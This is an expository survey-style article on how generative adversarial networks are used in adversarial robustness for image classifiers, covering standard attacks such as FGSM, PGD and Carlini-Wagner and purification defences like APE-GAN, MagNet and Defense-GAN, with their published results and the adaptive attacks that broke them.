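# Generative adversarial networks in adversarial robustness: purifying inputs, generating attacks, and training classifiers

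## Adversarial examples, GANs and the three places a generator can stand

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to keep giving correct answers when someone has altered its inputs to mislead it. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, neural networks that take a picture and return a label such as "cat" or "stop sign". Changes that a person would hardly notice can make these networks return the wrong label, often with high confidence.

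A generative adversarial network (GAN), introduced in 2014, is a pair of neural networks. The generator produces artificial samples, usually images, and the discriminator estimates whether a sample is real or generated. The two train against each other until the generator's output resembles the real data.

From about 2017, researchers began to combine GANs with work on adversarial examples. Some put a generator in front of a classifier to clean incoming images, some trained generators to produce the changes that fool classifiers, and others used such a generator during training so that the classifier would learn to resist its attacks. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (Akhtar and Mian, 2018), an early survey of the field, classed the cleaning methods as "network add-ons", meaning outside models attached to an unchanged classifier at test time. Whether a permanently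 attached generator offers a distinct kind of protection depends on what happens when an attacker knows it is there.

### Adversarial examples and budgets

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly to make a model misclassify it. The best-known one comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They shifted the pixel values of a panda photograph by 0.007, about the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record. The network GoogLeNet had classified the original correctly, but it labelled the altered picture a gibbon.

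Their explanation starts from a linear model, which multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker moves every pixel by a small amount $\epsilon$, up or down according to the sign of its weight, the output moves by $\epsilon m n$, where $n$ is the number of pixels and $m$ the average size of a weight. The effect on the output therefore grows with the size of the image, even though no pixel changes by more than $\epsilon$. Goodfellow and his co-authors argued that modern networks have the same weakness because their designers keep them close to linear, which makes them easier to train.

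Write $x$ for the original image, $y$ for its correct label and $\delta$ for the perturbation, so that the classifier receives $x+\delta$. The perturbation budget, epsilon, is the largest change the attacker may make, measured in a stated norm. Two norms matter here:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \qquad\qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}$$

An L-infinity budget lets the attacker change every pixel by at most epsilon. An L2 budget limits the overall size of the change, so the attacker can alter many pixels slightly or a few pixels heavily. Shifting all 784 pixels of a 28-by-28 image by 0.3 gives a perturbation of size 0.3 in L-infinity but 8.4 in L2. Both norms are conventions for comparing attacks, and Carlini and Wagner (2016) caution in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that no such distance measures human perception perfectly.

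Even then, papers use different units. On a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, a common L-infinity budget for colour images is 0.031, which other papers write as 8, counting in the 256 brightness levels of an image file. L2 figures are harder to compare because Carlini and Wagner report the plain Euclidean distance, whereas *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) normalises it by the number of pixels.

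Four image collections supply nearly all the measurements in this field:

- MNIST contains 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits.
- Fashion-MNIST has the same number of images, but they show articles of clothing.
- CIFAR-10 consists of small colour pictures in ten classes.
- ImageNet, in the version that classifiers use, has much larger photographs in 1,000 classes.

Athalye and his co-authors treat MNIST as a much easier dataset than CIFAR-10, and ImageNet as a much harder one. A defence that works on images of digits may give no protection on photographs.

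### FGSM, PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack

The loss $L(\theta, x, y)$ measures how wrong a classifier with weights $\theta$ is about image $x$ with label $y$. Training changes $\theta$ to make the loss small. An attacker with access to the classifier can use the same loss, keeping $\theta$ fixed and changing $x$ to make the loss large.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced along with the panda, does this in one step:

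$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \epsilon\,\operatorname{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

The gradient gives the direction in which to change each pixel to raise the loss. The sign function keeps only that direction, so every pixel moves by the full epsilon. The method needs only one gradient computation, which is usually enough to fool an undefended network. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran it on an ordinary MNIST classifier with an L-infinity budget of 0.3, and accuracy fell from 99.2 to 6.4 percent.

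Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step in smaller portions:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\Big(x^t + \alpha\,\operatorname{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\Big)$$

Here $S$ is the set of permitted perturbations, $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\Pi$ moves the result back to the nearest permitted image whenever a step leaves the budget. Because the attacker recomputes the gradient at each new point, PGD can follow a curved loss surface where FGSM would overshoot. Mądry's group started it from a random point inside the budget and used, for example, 40 steps of 0.01 on MNIST. To test whether the starting point mattered, they restarted PGD 100,000 times around each of a handful of test images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured from this that no attack using only gradients will do much better than PGD, but they did not prove it.

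The Carlini-Wagner (CW) attack minimises $\|\delta\|_p + c\cdot h(x+\delta)$, the size of the perturbation plus a weighted penalty $h$ that is zero or negative exactly when the classifier outputs the attacker's chosen wrong label. It therefore looks for the smallest perturbation that produces that label, whereas FGSM and PGD fix a maximum perturbation size and try to increase the classifier's loss as much as possible within that limit.

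A classifier's clean accuracy is its accuracy on unmodified inputs, and its robust accuracy is its accuracy on inputs modified by such attacks within a stated budget. The measured robust accuracy is an upper bound, since a better attack may lower it. It also means little when the budget is too large. An attacker who can change each pixel by more than half its range can turn any picture uniformly grey, as Mądry and colleagues remark about an earlier paper that reported 70 percent accuracy at a budget of 0.7.

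### What the attacker knows

Robust accuracy also depends on how much the attacker knows. The weakest attacker worth considering can only submit images and read the labels. Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, call this a black-box attack. It is still a real threat because adversarial examples transfer, meaning that an image that fools one network often fools another. The attacker can send a few images to the target, train a substitute network on the returned labels, and run FGSM on the substitute. Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018), in *Defense-GAN*, simulated such an attacker with 150 genuine images and some synthetic ones. The resulting FGSM examples cut the accuracy of undefended classifiers by up to 70 percent.

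A better-informed attacker has the classifier's architecture and weights but does not know that it has a defence. The best-informed attacker knows both the classifier and the defence, and can compute gradients through both.

The literature is careless about the line between these last two, because "white-box" can cover either. Akhtar and Mian, like Wiyatno's group, define a white-box attack as one with complete knowledge of the targeted model and do not mention a separate defence. Samangouei and colleagues and Athalye and colleagues explicitly include the defence in what the attacker knows. For a bare classifier the definitions coincide. Once somebody has put a cleaning network in front of it, they come apart. Athalye's group writes the protected system as

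$$\hat f(x) = f(g(x))$$

where $f$ is the original classifier and $g$ the module that alters the input first. An attacker who ignores $g$ searches for a $\delta$ that makes $f(x+\delta)$ wrong. The deployed system never computes $f(x+\delta)$. It computes $f(g(x+\delta))$, so the attacker has optimised against the wrong function, and a failure is no evidence that the right function lacks adversarial examples. A claim of white-box robustness covers every perturbation within the budget, including those that someone would find only by studying $g$. Only an attacker who knows both parts can put that claim to the test.

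The CIFAR-10 results of Mądry and colleagues suggest how much this knowledge helps an attacker, although their defence was a training method with no separate module. They used seven-step PGD to build adversarial images, first on an ordinarily trained copy of the network and then on the defended network itself. The defended network classified 86.0 percent of the first set correctly but only 50.0 percent of the second, so the first test alone would have made the defence look much stronger than it was.

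An adaptive attack is designed with full knowledge of the defence and targets the whole defended system. (*Adversarial Attacks and Defences*, by Chakraborty, Alam and colleagues (2018), uses "adaptive" differently, for a black-box attacker who chooses which queries to send.) An attacker facing a randomised defence normally knows the distribution of the random numbers but not the actual draws, though Samangouei's group also considered an attacker who has the random seed. A defence offered only as protection against black-box attackers does not have to withstand an adaptive white-box attack, so Athalye's group left one such method out of their study. They also note that one working attack is enough to refute a defence, while its designer has to show that no attack can work.

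### Gradient masking

FGSM, PGD and the CW attack all follow gradients, so a defence can defeat them either by removing the adversarial examples within the budget or by making the gradients useless for finding them. The second approach is called gradient masking, and it makes a model appear robust even though the adversarial examples remain.

Gradient masking can arise by accident during training. Athalye's group reserved the term "obfuscated gradients" for defences whose design makes masking inevitable, and traced these gradients to a few causes. An operation may have no derivative, or a numerically unstable one. The defence may draw random numbers at test time, so that a gradient computed with one draw is misleading for the next. Or it may feed its output back into itself many times, until the gradient vanishes or explodes. A module that cleans images can easily have one of these properties,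 even if its designer did not intend to obscure the gradients.

Something is wrong if the one-step attack FGSM beats PGD, if a black-box attack outperforms a white-box one, or if random sampling inside the budget finds adversarial examples that the gradient search missed. A larger budget should produce more successful attacks, and an unlimited budget should reduce accuracy to zero. Athalye's group offered these as typical signs and did not claim that they catch every case.

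They then examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, all of which claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical guarantee. Seven depended on obfuscated gradients. Using attacks designed to overcome this, they defeated six of the seven completely and one partially, within the attack limits that the defences' designers had chosen. Robust accuracies reported before 2018 therefore need rechecking if they rest on unadapted FGSM or CW attacks, as many of the early figures for GAN-based defences do.

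### Two min-max games

Adversarial training is the defence against which most others measure themselves. It means training a classifier on adversarial examples computed against its current weights. Goodfellow's group did this with FGSM in 2014, giving clean and attacked images equal weight, and the error of their MNIST network on FGSM examples fell from 89.4 to 17.9 percent. They already described the procedure as learning to play "an adversarial game". Mądry's group later wrote the game down in the form that has become standard:

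$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The inner maximisation is the attack, which searches for the permitted perturbation of each training image that most increases the current classifier's loss. The outer minimisation is the training, which adjusts the weights to reduce the average loss on those worst cases. In practice, the algorithm runs a few steps of PGD on each batch of images, then updates the weights once on the perturbed batch.

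If the inner maximum were exact, a small value of the whole expression would guarantee that almost no permitted perturbation succeeds. PGD only approximates it, so the quality of the defence depends on the quality of the attack used in training. When Mądry's group trained networks on FGSM examples with a large budget, the networks resisted FGSM's narrow range of perturbations but had no robustness to PGD. Against the strongest white-box attacks in the group's 2017 tests, the PGD-trained MNIST network kept 89.3 percent accuracy at a budget of 0.3, and the PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network kept 45.8 percent at a budget of 8. PGD training also reduced clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 87.3 percent, compared with 95.2 percent for a wide network of the same family after ordinary training.

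A GAN has an objective of the same outward shape:

$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\log D(x)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\log\big(1 - D(G(z))\big)\big]$$

Here $z$ is a latent code, a short vector of random numbers, and $G(z)$ is the image the generator makes from it. $D(x)$ is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that $x$ is real. Updates to the discriminator raise the expression by pushing $D$ towards 1 on real images and towards 0 on generated ones. Updates to the generator lower it by producing images that the discriminator rates as probably real. In theory, the best generator reproduces the distribution of the real data exactly.

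*NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017), an introduction to GANs, describes this version as a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss, with minimisation in the outer loop and maximisation in the inner one. That description also fits adversarial training, although the two games differ in content.

| | Adversarial training | GAN |
|---|---|---|
| Minimising player | The classifier | The generator |
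| Maximising player | A perturbation, computed afresh for each image | The discriminator |
| What they contest | The loss on correctly labelled images | How well the discriminator separates real images from generated ones |
| Restriction on the maximising player | The perturbation budget | None beyond the discriminator's architecture |
| Kept after training | The classifier | Usually the generator |

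Adversarial training and GANs both train a network that judges images. In adversarial training that network is the product, while in a GAN it is mostly a training aid that is discarded afterwards. Success in adversarial training is judged on each image and everything within epsilon of it, whereas a good GAN matches a whole collection of images, with no guarantee about any particular one. Because the shared vocabulary causes confusion, Wiyatno's group warns in its glossary that GAN researchers use "adversarial training" to mean the contest between generator and discriminator, not the defence of that name.

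Another difference is that the maximising player in adversarial training is a search procedure with no weights, so it starts from scratch on every image. A generator network could take its place and learn, over many images, what kind of perturbation works.

### One image, three positions

Take a handwritten 7 from MNIST and a classifier that labels it correctly.

In the first position, the generator stands in front of the classifier at test time. Suppose an attacker has perturbed the 7 so that the classifier alone would label it a 3. The generator takes the altered image and outputs a new one, which is all the classifier receives. Ideally, the new image keeps the strokes of the 7 but not the perturbation. A module that alters inputs in this way is a purifier (Akhtar and Mian write "rectifier"). APE-GAN removes perturbations in one pass through a network trained to do so, while Defense-GAN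 searches the images its generator can produce for the one nearest to the input. Samangouei's group describes Defense-GAN as "an add-on or pre-processing step", and it leaves the classifier's structure unchanged. Since nobody knows in advance which images are perturbed, clean images must pass through the purifier too, and any detail they lose there lowers accuracy on clean images.

An attacker can also use a generator. Given the clean 7, it produces a perturbation within the budget in a single forward pass. The attacker adds the perturbation to the image, and the classifier labels the result a 3. PGD would have needed dozens of gradient computations for this one image. An attack generator needs only one pass because it was trained beforehand on many images, using the responses of the target classifier or a substitute. AdvGAN is the standard example. The related *NAG* (2017) uses a GAN-like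 framework to model the whole distribution of perturbations that fool a classifier.

In the last arrangement, the 7 belongs to the training set. An attack generator perturbs the image, and training updates the classifier's weights so that it still labels the perturbed image a 7. Training then updates the generator's weights to find perturbations that fool the new classifier, and the two updates alternate until training ends. The generator is not used at test time, so a new 7 goes straight to the classifier. The Generative Adversarial Trainer, also from 2017, works roughly this way.

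The generator's position determines what an adaptive attack has to deal with. If the generator purifies inputs, the attacker faces $f(g(x))$ and needs usable gradients through $g$ or a way to do without them, so gradient masking is the first thing to suspect when such a defence looks strong. A generator used only in training changes the classifier's weights but is absent at inference, so ordinary white-box PGD on the classifier attacks the whole system. This defence can fail in the same way as FGSM training, because the classifier may have learned to resist the perturbations its own generator produced and few others.

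## Networks trained to remove perturbations

The simplest purifier is a network that takes an altered image and outputs a cleaned one in a single forward pass. It needs perturbed images to train on, which are easy to produce because anyone with a classifier can generate thousands of them with FGSM. Shen, Jin and colleagues (2017) trained such a network as the generator of a GAN in *APE-GAN*, short for "adversarial perturbation elimination with GAN".

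### How APE-GAN learns to restore an image

Each training pair consists of a clean image $x$ and a copy $x_{\text{adv}}$ perturbed by FGSM, with an L-infinity budget of 0.3 on MNIST, 0.1 on CIFAR-10 and 8/255 on ImageNet. The generator $G$ takes $x_{\text{adv}}$ as input, instead of the random latent code used in an ordinary GAN, and is trained to make its output $G(x_{\text{adv}})$ match $x$. Its first layers shrink the image to coarser feature maps, and its later layers expand these back to full size.

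The discriminator $D$ receives clean images and reconstructions and learns to tell them apart. Shen's group writes the contest as

$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\log D(x)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{x_{\text{adv}}}\big[\log D(G(x_{\text{adv}}))\big]$$

As in an ordinary GAN, the discriminator is trained to raise this expression and the generator to lower it, here by producing reconstructions that the discriminator classifies as clean. The paper also restates the discriminator's objective as a loss to minimise, but this loss adds the two logarithms instead of subtracting one from the other. Minimising it as written would train the discriminator to classify every image as clean, so the sign on the reconstruction term must be a mistake.

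The generator minimises a weighted sum of two losses:

$$l = 0.7\, l_{\text{mse}} + 0.3\, l_{\text{adv}}$$

Here $l_{\text{mse}}$ is the mean squared difference between the pixels of $G(x_{\text{adv}})$ and those of $x$, and $l_{\text{adv}}$ grows as the discriminator assigns a lower probability to the reconstruction being a clean image. The discriminator tests only whether an image looks clean, so a convincing 3 would give a low $l_{\text{adv}}$ even if the original was a 7. The pixel error penalizes this change because it compares each reconstruction with its own original.

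The generator is updated twice for each discriminator update because the discriminator otherwise learns too fast. After training, only the generator is used, and it processes inputs before they reach the classifier. Shen's group trained one generator per dataset and used it to protect several classifiers.

### What APE-GAN removed

The table gives error rates in percent, without APE-GAN and then with it. The L0 version of the CW attack minimises the number of pixels it changes.

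| Test images | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.8 → 1.2 | 9.9 → 10.3 | 22.9 → 24.0 |
| FGSM | 96.3 → 2.8 | 77.8 → 26.4 | 72.9 → 40.1 |
| CW, L2 | 100 → 1.5 | 100 → 30.5 | 99.7 → 26.1 |
| CW, L0 | 100 → 27.0 | 100 → 46.9 | 100 → 29.4 |

Purification only slightly reduces accuracy on clean images. The CW figures for CIFAR-10 come from a weaker classifier that misclassified 20.2 percent of clean images, so the 30.5 percent error after purification is only 10.3 points above that baseline.

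On ImageNet, a purifier trained only on FGSM images did better against the CW attack than against FGSM, although CW is supposed to be the stronger attack. This is probably because, at the confidence setting that Shen's group used, CW's objective doesn't push the image any further once the wrong label has narrowly won, so almost any disturbance may restore the correct label. Such delicate perturbations are an easy test for a purifier. The group also had to store its adversarial images as floating-point numbers, because rounding the pixels to 256 brightness levels would have seriously degraded them.

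The defense is less effective against perturbations larger than those in its training data. On MNIST, the error rises from 2.8 percent at the training budget of 0.3 to 21.0 percent at 0.4. On CIFAR-10, it rises from 26.4 percent at 0.1 to 45.2 percent at 0.2 and 63.4 percent at 0.4. The ImageNet error barely changes between 4/255 and 16/255, but neither does the error of the undefended network, so the larger FGSM steps were barely stronger attacks.

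Shen's group also compared APE-GAN with adversarial training. On CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.1, the adversarially trained network had an error of 12.2 percent, compared with 26.4 percent for APE-GAN. Placing APE-GAN in front of that network raised its error to 23.7 percent. At a budget of 0.3, APE-GAN had the lower error, at 55.9 percent compared with 73.7 percent for adversarial training.

Shen and his co-authors present these results as resistance to white-box attacks, but in the narrower sense of the term, because they computed the test images against the classifier alone. They show that a network trained on one kind of perturbation can remove several others if the attacker targeted an unprotected classifier.

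### Two purifiers without a GAN

*Defense against Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Akhtar, Liu and Mian, 2017) presents the Perturbation Rectifying Network (PRN), which addresses a narrower threat, the universal perturbation. This is a single pattern that fools a classifier on most images, so an attacker can compute it once and add it to any image. The PRN consists of extra layers placed before the classifier's first layer. During training, the classifier's weights stay frozen while the extra layers learn to make the joint network's label for a perturbed image match the classifier's label for the clean version. The loss is therefore based on labels and has no term that measures how closely the PRN's output resembles the original image.

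A separate detector takes the difference between the PRN's input and output, computes the strength of each spatial frequency in it, and passes these numbers to a support vector machine, a two-way classifier. If the detector finds a perturbation, the image classifier receives the PRN's output. Otherwise, it receives the uncorrected image. Needless correction can reduce accuracy on clean images by one or two points, and the detector prevents most of this loss.

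Akhtar's group tested the system on ImageNet photographs, half of which had perturbations that were not used to train the PRN. With the PRN, GoogLeNet kept up to 97.5 percent of its clean accuracy. A network with no defence could still have kept about 60 percent, since half the images were clean and the perturbations changed at least 80 percent of labels on the other half. Akhtar and Mian later listed the PRN among the network add-ons in their survey.

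Meng and Chen (2017), in *MagNet*, used no adversarial images in training. Their purifier is an autoencoder, a network that encodes an image and then tries to reproduce it. They assume that natural images lie on or near a manifold, a thin surface within the space of all possible pixel combinations, and that adversarial examples lie off it. An autoencoder trained to reproduce only natural images should then move a slightly perturbed image back towards the manifold. Images too far away for this are left to detectors. One kind rejects any image that the autoencoder reproduces badly, and another rejects any image for which the classifier's output changes too much after the image passes through the autoencoder.

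MagNet correctly handled 99.5 percent of MNIST images and 93.7 percent of CIFAR-10 images under the L2 version of the CW attack, which reduced the undefended classifiers' accuracy to zero. Meng and Chen count a rejected image as correct, so these figures cannot be compared directly with APE-GAN's. MagNet also lowered accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images from 90.6 to 86.8 percent, a larger loss than APE-GAN's.

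### What the discriminator adds

Three years before APE-GAN, Gu and Rigazio (2014), in *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples*, trained a small autoencoder on the same kind of pairs, without a discriminator. It mapped adversarial MNIST images to their originals and clean images to themselves. The adversarial images fooled the classifiers almost every time, and the autoencoder corrected at least 90 percent of those errors, even on images made against a classifier not used in its training. The attacks differ from those Shen used, but denoising without a discriminator can evidently correct most adversarial errors on MNIST.

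Shen and his co-authors wrote that the usual denoising loss should give satisfactory results, and added the discriminator to encourage outputs on the manifold of clean images. They didn't report results for a generator trained without the discriminator, so their results don't show how much it contributed to APE-GAN's success.

Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2020), in *A Self-supervised Approach for Adversarial Robustness*, train a Neural Representation Purifier (NRP) with a pixel loss, a discriminator loss and a feature loss, which compares the responses of a fixed, pre-trained network to the purified and the clean image. They credit the discriminator with restoring fine texture, so that the classifier stays accurate on ordinary images. The discriminator counteracts the blur that arises because a network that minimises squared pixel error tends to average over details it cannot determine. When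 they removed the feature loss, training failed to converge to anything meaningful and the defence weakened.

Blur can also be reduced without a discriminator. In *Purifying Adversarial Perturbation with Adversarially Trained Auto-encoders* (2019), Li, Tian and colleagues found that an autoencoder with a narrow middle layer made harder images blurry and lowered clean accuracy, so they added connections that carry fine detail directly from the early layers to the late ones. Naseer's group avoided a direct connection from input to output because it might also let the perturbation through.

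Later work trains purifiers in different ways. *Diffusion or Non-Diffusion Adversarial Defenses* (2025) uses a plain pixel-difference loss. *RemedyGS* (2025), a defence for software that builds three-dimensional scenes from photographs, still trains its purifier against a discriminator, to bring the purified images closer to the distribution of clean ones. Neither choice establishes that a purifier is secure. A discriminator evaluates the purifier's outputs only for the perturbations used in training. If those perturbations come from FGSM applied to the classifier without the purifier, training doesn't cover the ones an adaptive attacker would make.

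### Purifier and classifier as one network

APE-GAN's generator consists of the same kinds of layers as a classifier, all of them differentiable. Join it to the classifier and the result is simply a deeper classifier. By the chain rule, the gradient an attacker needs is

$$\nabla_x L\big(f(g(x)), y\big) = J_g(x)^{\top}\, \nabla_u L\big(f(u), y\big)\Big|_{u = g(x)}$$

where $g$ is the purifier and $J_g(x)$ records how each pixel of its output changes with each pixel of its input. Ordinary deep-learning software computes the whole product in one backward pass. FGSM, PGD and the CW attack then work on $f(g(x))$ exactly as they work on $f$. (Defense-GAN's search is harder to differentiate.)

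In 2014, Gu and Rigazio attacked their autoencoder and classifier as a single stacked network and found adversarial examples with smaller distortions than the classifier alone had required. For their convolutional network, the average distortion fell from 0.095 to 0.038. They suggested that the autoencoder had blind spots of its own because it had been trained without reference to classification. Meng and Chen also conceded that, for a white-box attacker, MagNet and its classifier form "a new composite classifier". When the attacker knew the purifier's weights, accuracy on CW examples fell to about zero.

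Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested APE-GAN in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*. They modified the CW attack only by replacing the classifier's output on $x'$ with its output on $G(x')$. For each image, they targeted a randomly chosen incorrect label. The table shows the results beside those of their attack on MagNet, with distortion measured as the mean L2 distance from the original image.

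| Defence | Dataset | Attack success | Distortion, undefended | Distortion, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APE-GAN | MNIST | 100% | 2.04 | 2.17 |
| APE-GAN | CIFAR-10 | 100% | 0.43 | 0.72 |
| MagNet | MNIST | 99% | 1.64 | 2.25 |
| MagNet | CIFAR-10 | 100% | 0.30 | 0.45 |

The attack has no fixed limit on distortion, so its success alone would prove little. The evidence against APE-GAN is how little distortion the attack needs. On MNIST it needs about 6 percent more than it does without the defense. On CIFAR-10 it needs 67 percent more, but the total is still small. A distance of 0.72 spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image changes each value by only about three brightness levels out of 256.

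Carlini and Wagner also found that the generator strengthened the perturbations in their adversarial examples. The mean distance from the original images rose from 4.3 before reconstruction to 5.8 after it, and faint lines in the input became more pronounced. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2021) observed the same effect on CIFAR-10 in *Improving White-box Robustness of Pre-processing Defenses via Joint Adversarial Training*. Purification raised the average distance from the clean image, measured as the sum of absolute pixel differences, from 7.51 to 18.68.

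Adding a purifier can therefore make a classifier significantly less accurate under attack. Zhou's group found this when it placed APE-GAN, NRP and a third denoiser, HGD, in front of adversarially trained classifiers and attacked each purifier and classifier together. The group argues that one cause is that purifiers usually train on a fixed set of examples made against the classifier alone, which doesn't prepare them for attacks that also target the purifier. Retraining APE-GAN and HGD on examples made against the full system improved them but did not entirely remove the problem.

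The one-network argument establishes that an attacker can compute the right gradients. It does not follow that small adversarial examples must exist for every purifier. Li's group trained an autoencoder, called AdvAE, with the same min-max objective as adversarial training, except that the classifier's weights $\theta$ stay fixed and only the autoencoder's weights $\phi$ change:

$$\min_\phi \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L\big(\theta, g_\phi(x+\delta), y\big) + \lambda\, d\big(g_\phi(x), x\big)\Big]$$

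The second term penalises changes to clean images and proved unnecessary on MNIST. Under white-box attacks on that dataset, AdvAE, which has no discriminator, kept 94.8 percent accuracy against PGD and 82.7 percent against CW. HGD kept 1.3 and 0 percent, no better than the undefended network. Ordinary adversarial training of the classifier did best, at 97.2 and 93.0 percent. These results come from single training runs on an easy dataset, and PGD used the same settings in testing as in training. Even so, the gap between AdvAE and HGD suggests that a purifier's robustness depends mainly on which attacks it is trained on.

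### Relying on secrecy

A defender can reply that real attackers may not know the purifier, an argument Akhtar's group partly relied on. The group conceded in a footnote that the PRN and the classifier together are differentiable and may be vulnerable to stronger attacks "if PRN is not secretive", but added that the detector would catch stronger perturbations more easily. Meng and Chen argued for a grey-box setting, in which the attacker knows the design and training data of the defence but not its weights. They trained eight autoencoders, encouraging them to differ, and picked one at random for each test. CW examples made against one autoencoder nearly always defeated it, but accuracy stayed above 90 percent when the defender used another. When the defender chose at random, accuracy was a little over 80 percent, about what one would expect if the attacker guesses right one time in eight.

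In that experiment, the attacker prepares for only one autoencoder. Carlini and Wagner trained 32 of their own and searched for perturbations that fooled all of them at once. To get past MagNet's detectors, they added a penalty for being detected and made their own detectors stricter than the defender's. They then tested the finished images on a MagNet whose weights they had not used. The attack achieved the 99 and 100 percent success rates in the table, so hiding the weights gave MagNet almost no protection, even with its detectors.

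Hiding the whole defence is a stronger form of secrecy, and it stops some attacks. MagNet still resisted the original CW attack when the attacker was unaware of the defence. But *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against $L_1$-based Adversarial Examples* (2018) reports that MagNet fails against examples built with the L1 norm, the sum of absolute pixel changes, even when the attacker does not know a defence is present. Minimising the L1 norm tends to concentrate changes in fewer pixels. APE-GAN also performed worse against the L0 attack than against the L2 version on all three datasets.

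The PRN has a similar gap. *Generalizable Data-free Objective for Crafting Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2018) tested it on GoogLeNet with universal perturbations from different algorithms. It remained effective against the algorithm that had generated its training examples but performed very poorly against a new one. Several simple image transformations did better. The new perturbations succeeded because they differed from the PRN's training data, and an attacker can find such a method without knowing that a PRN is in use.

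There is less evidence on whether secrecy protects APE-GAN. Carlini and Wagner had its weights when they attacked it, and did not test whether adversarial examples made against a copy would transfer. They advise anyone defending a grey-box claim to run that test using a local copy of the defence, because transferring examples from an unprotected classifier underestimates what an attacker without the weights can do.

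## Projecting an input onto what a generator can produce

An ordinary gradient attack defeated APE-GAN because its purifier is a single differentiable network. Defense-GAN, which Samangouei and colleagues presented in 2018, instead searches its generator's possible outputs for the image closest to the input, and the classifier receives only that image. To get the gradient of the whole system, an attacker has to differentiate through the search. Because this is hard, Defense-GAN was the one defence that Athalye and colleagues only partially defeated in their 2018 study.

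### How the search works

Samangouei's group used a Wasserstein GAN (WGAN), a variant that trains more stably than the original, and trained it on unmodified images only. Its objective is

$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[D(x)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[D(G(z))\big]$$

which compares the discriminator's average output on real images with its average output on generated ones. The discriminator plays no part after training. Since the GAN never encounters an adversarial example, it isn't tuned to any particular attack, as APE-GAN was to FGSM.

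The range of a generator is the set of all outputs it can produce as its latent code varies. To clean an image $x$, Defense-GAN looks for the code

$$z^* = \arg\min_z \|G(z) - x\|_2^2$$

and passes $G(z^*)$ to the classifier. In geometric terms, it projects the image onto the range. No formula gives $z^*$, and the error has many local minima, so the defence takes $L$ steps of gradient descent from each of $R$ random starting codes and keeps the best result. Most of the group's tests used 200 steps and 10 starts. The classifier can learn from the original training images or from their reconstructions. The two versions performed about equally well in most MNIST tests, and the figures below are for reconstructions.

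The method assumes that clean images lie close to the generator's range, so that projection barely changes them, and that adversarial perturbations point away from the range, so that projection removes them. Samangouei and colleagues support the first assumption by showing theoretically that if the GAN has enough capacity and its training converges to the data distribution, the average distance from a real image to the nearest generated one shrinks to zero. For the second, they offer only the hypothesis that adversarial noise follows a different distribution from the training images.

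Geometry gives some reason to expect projection to remove small perturbations. A generator whose code has $k$ numbers can produce a surface of at most $k$ dimensions inside the $n$-dimensional space of pixel values. If that surface is nearly flat over the distance of a small perturbation, a perturbation in a random direction has, on average, only $k/n$ of its squared length along the surface. Since $k$ is much smaller than $n$, projection removes nearly all of the perturbation. This reasoning applies to random directions, but an attacker can choose the direction deliberately.

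### An example with two pixels

Suppose an image has only two pixels, $x_1$ and $x_2$, which can take any real value. The generator can produce only images whose two pixels are equal, so its range is the line $x_1 = x_2$. The classifier computes the score $2x_1 - x_2 - 1.2$ and labels the image B if the score is positive and A otherwise. The clean image $(1, 1)$ scores $-0.2$, so the classifier labels it A.

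Adding the perturbation $(0.3, -0.3)$ gives $(1.3, 0.7)$. This image scores $0.7$, and the classifier alone would label it B. At the nearest point on the line, both pixels equal the average of the two perturbed values, so projection returns the image to $(1, 1)$ and the label to A.

Adding $(0.3, 0.3)$ instead gives the image $(1.3, 1.3)$, which scores $0.1$ and is also labeled B. This image already lies on the line, so projection doesn't change it and the label stays wrong. The two perturbations are the same size in both L-infinity and L2.

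The first perturbation is exactly what FGSM produces against the classifier alone. The score has the gradient $(2, -1)$, so FGSM raises the first pixel and lowers the second by the same amount. Projection cancels this change at any budget, and a test that used only such perturbations would find the defence perfect. The defended system actually computes

$$\frac{x_1 + x_2}{2} - 1.2$$

and FGSM against this score raises both pixels.

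Projection helps a little, even against an attacker who knows about it. The smallest L2 perturbation that fools the classifier has length about 0.09 without projection and about 0.28 with it. How much projection helps depends on where the classifier's boundary crosses the generator's range, which here is at $(1.2, 1.2)$, close to the clean image. Retraining the generator to follow the line more accurately would not move that crossing, because the classifier determines the boundary.

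### The original results

Samangouei's group tested Defense-GAN on four classifiers, three of them convolutional. One of those three, model A, classified 99.7 percent of clean MNIST images correctly without a defence. White-box FGSM with an L-infinity budget of 0.3 reduced this to 21.7 percent. With Defense-GAN, model A's accuracy was 98.8 percent under the same attack and 98.9 percent under the L2 version of the CW attack. The lowest MNIST accuracy with Defense-GAN for any of the four classifiers was 91.6 percent, under CW. With MagNet, accuracy stayed below 20 percent throughout. With adversarial training, model A's accuracy was 65.1 percent under FGSM and 7.7 percent under CW, but the group trained with FGSM examples, which was by then known to be a weak form of adversarial training.

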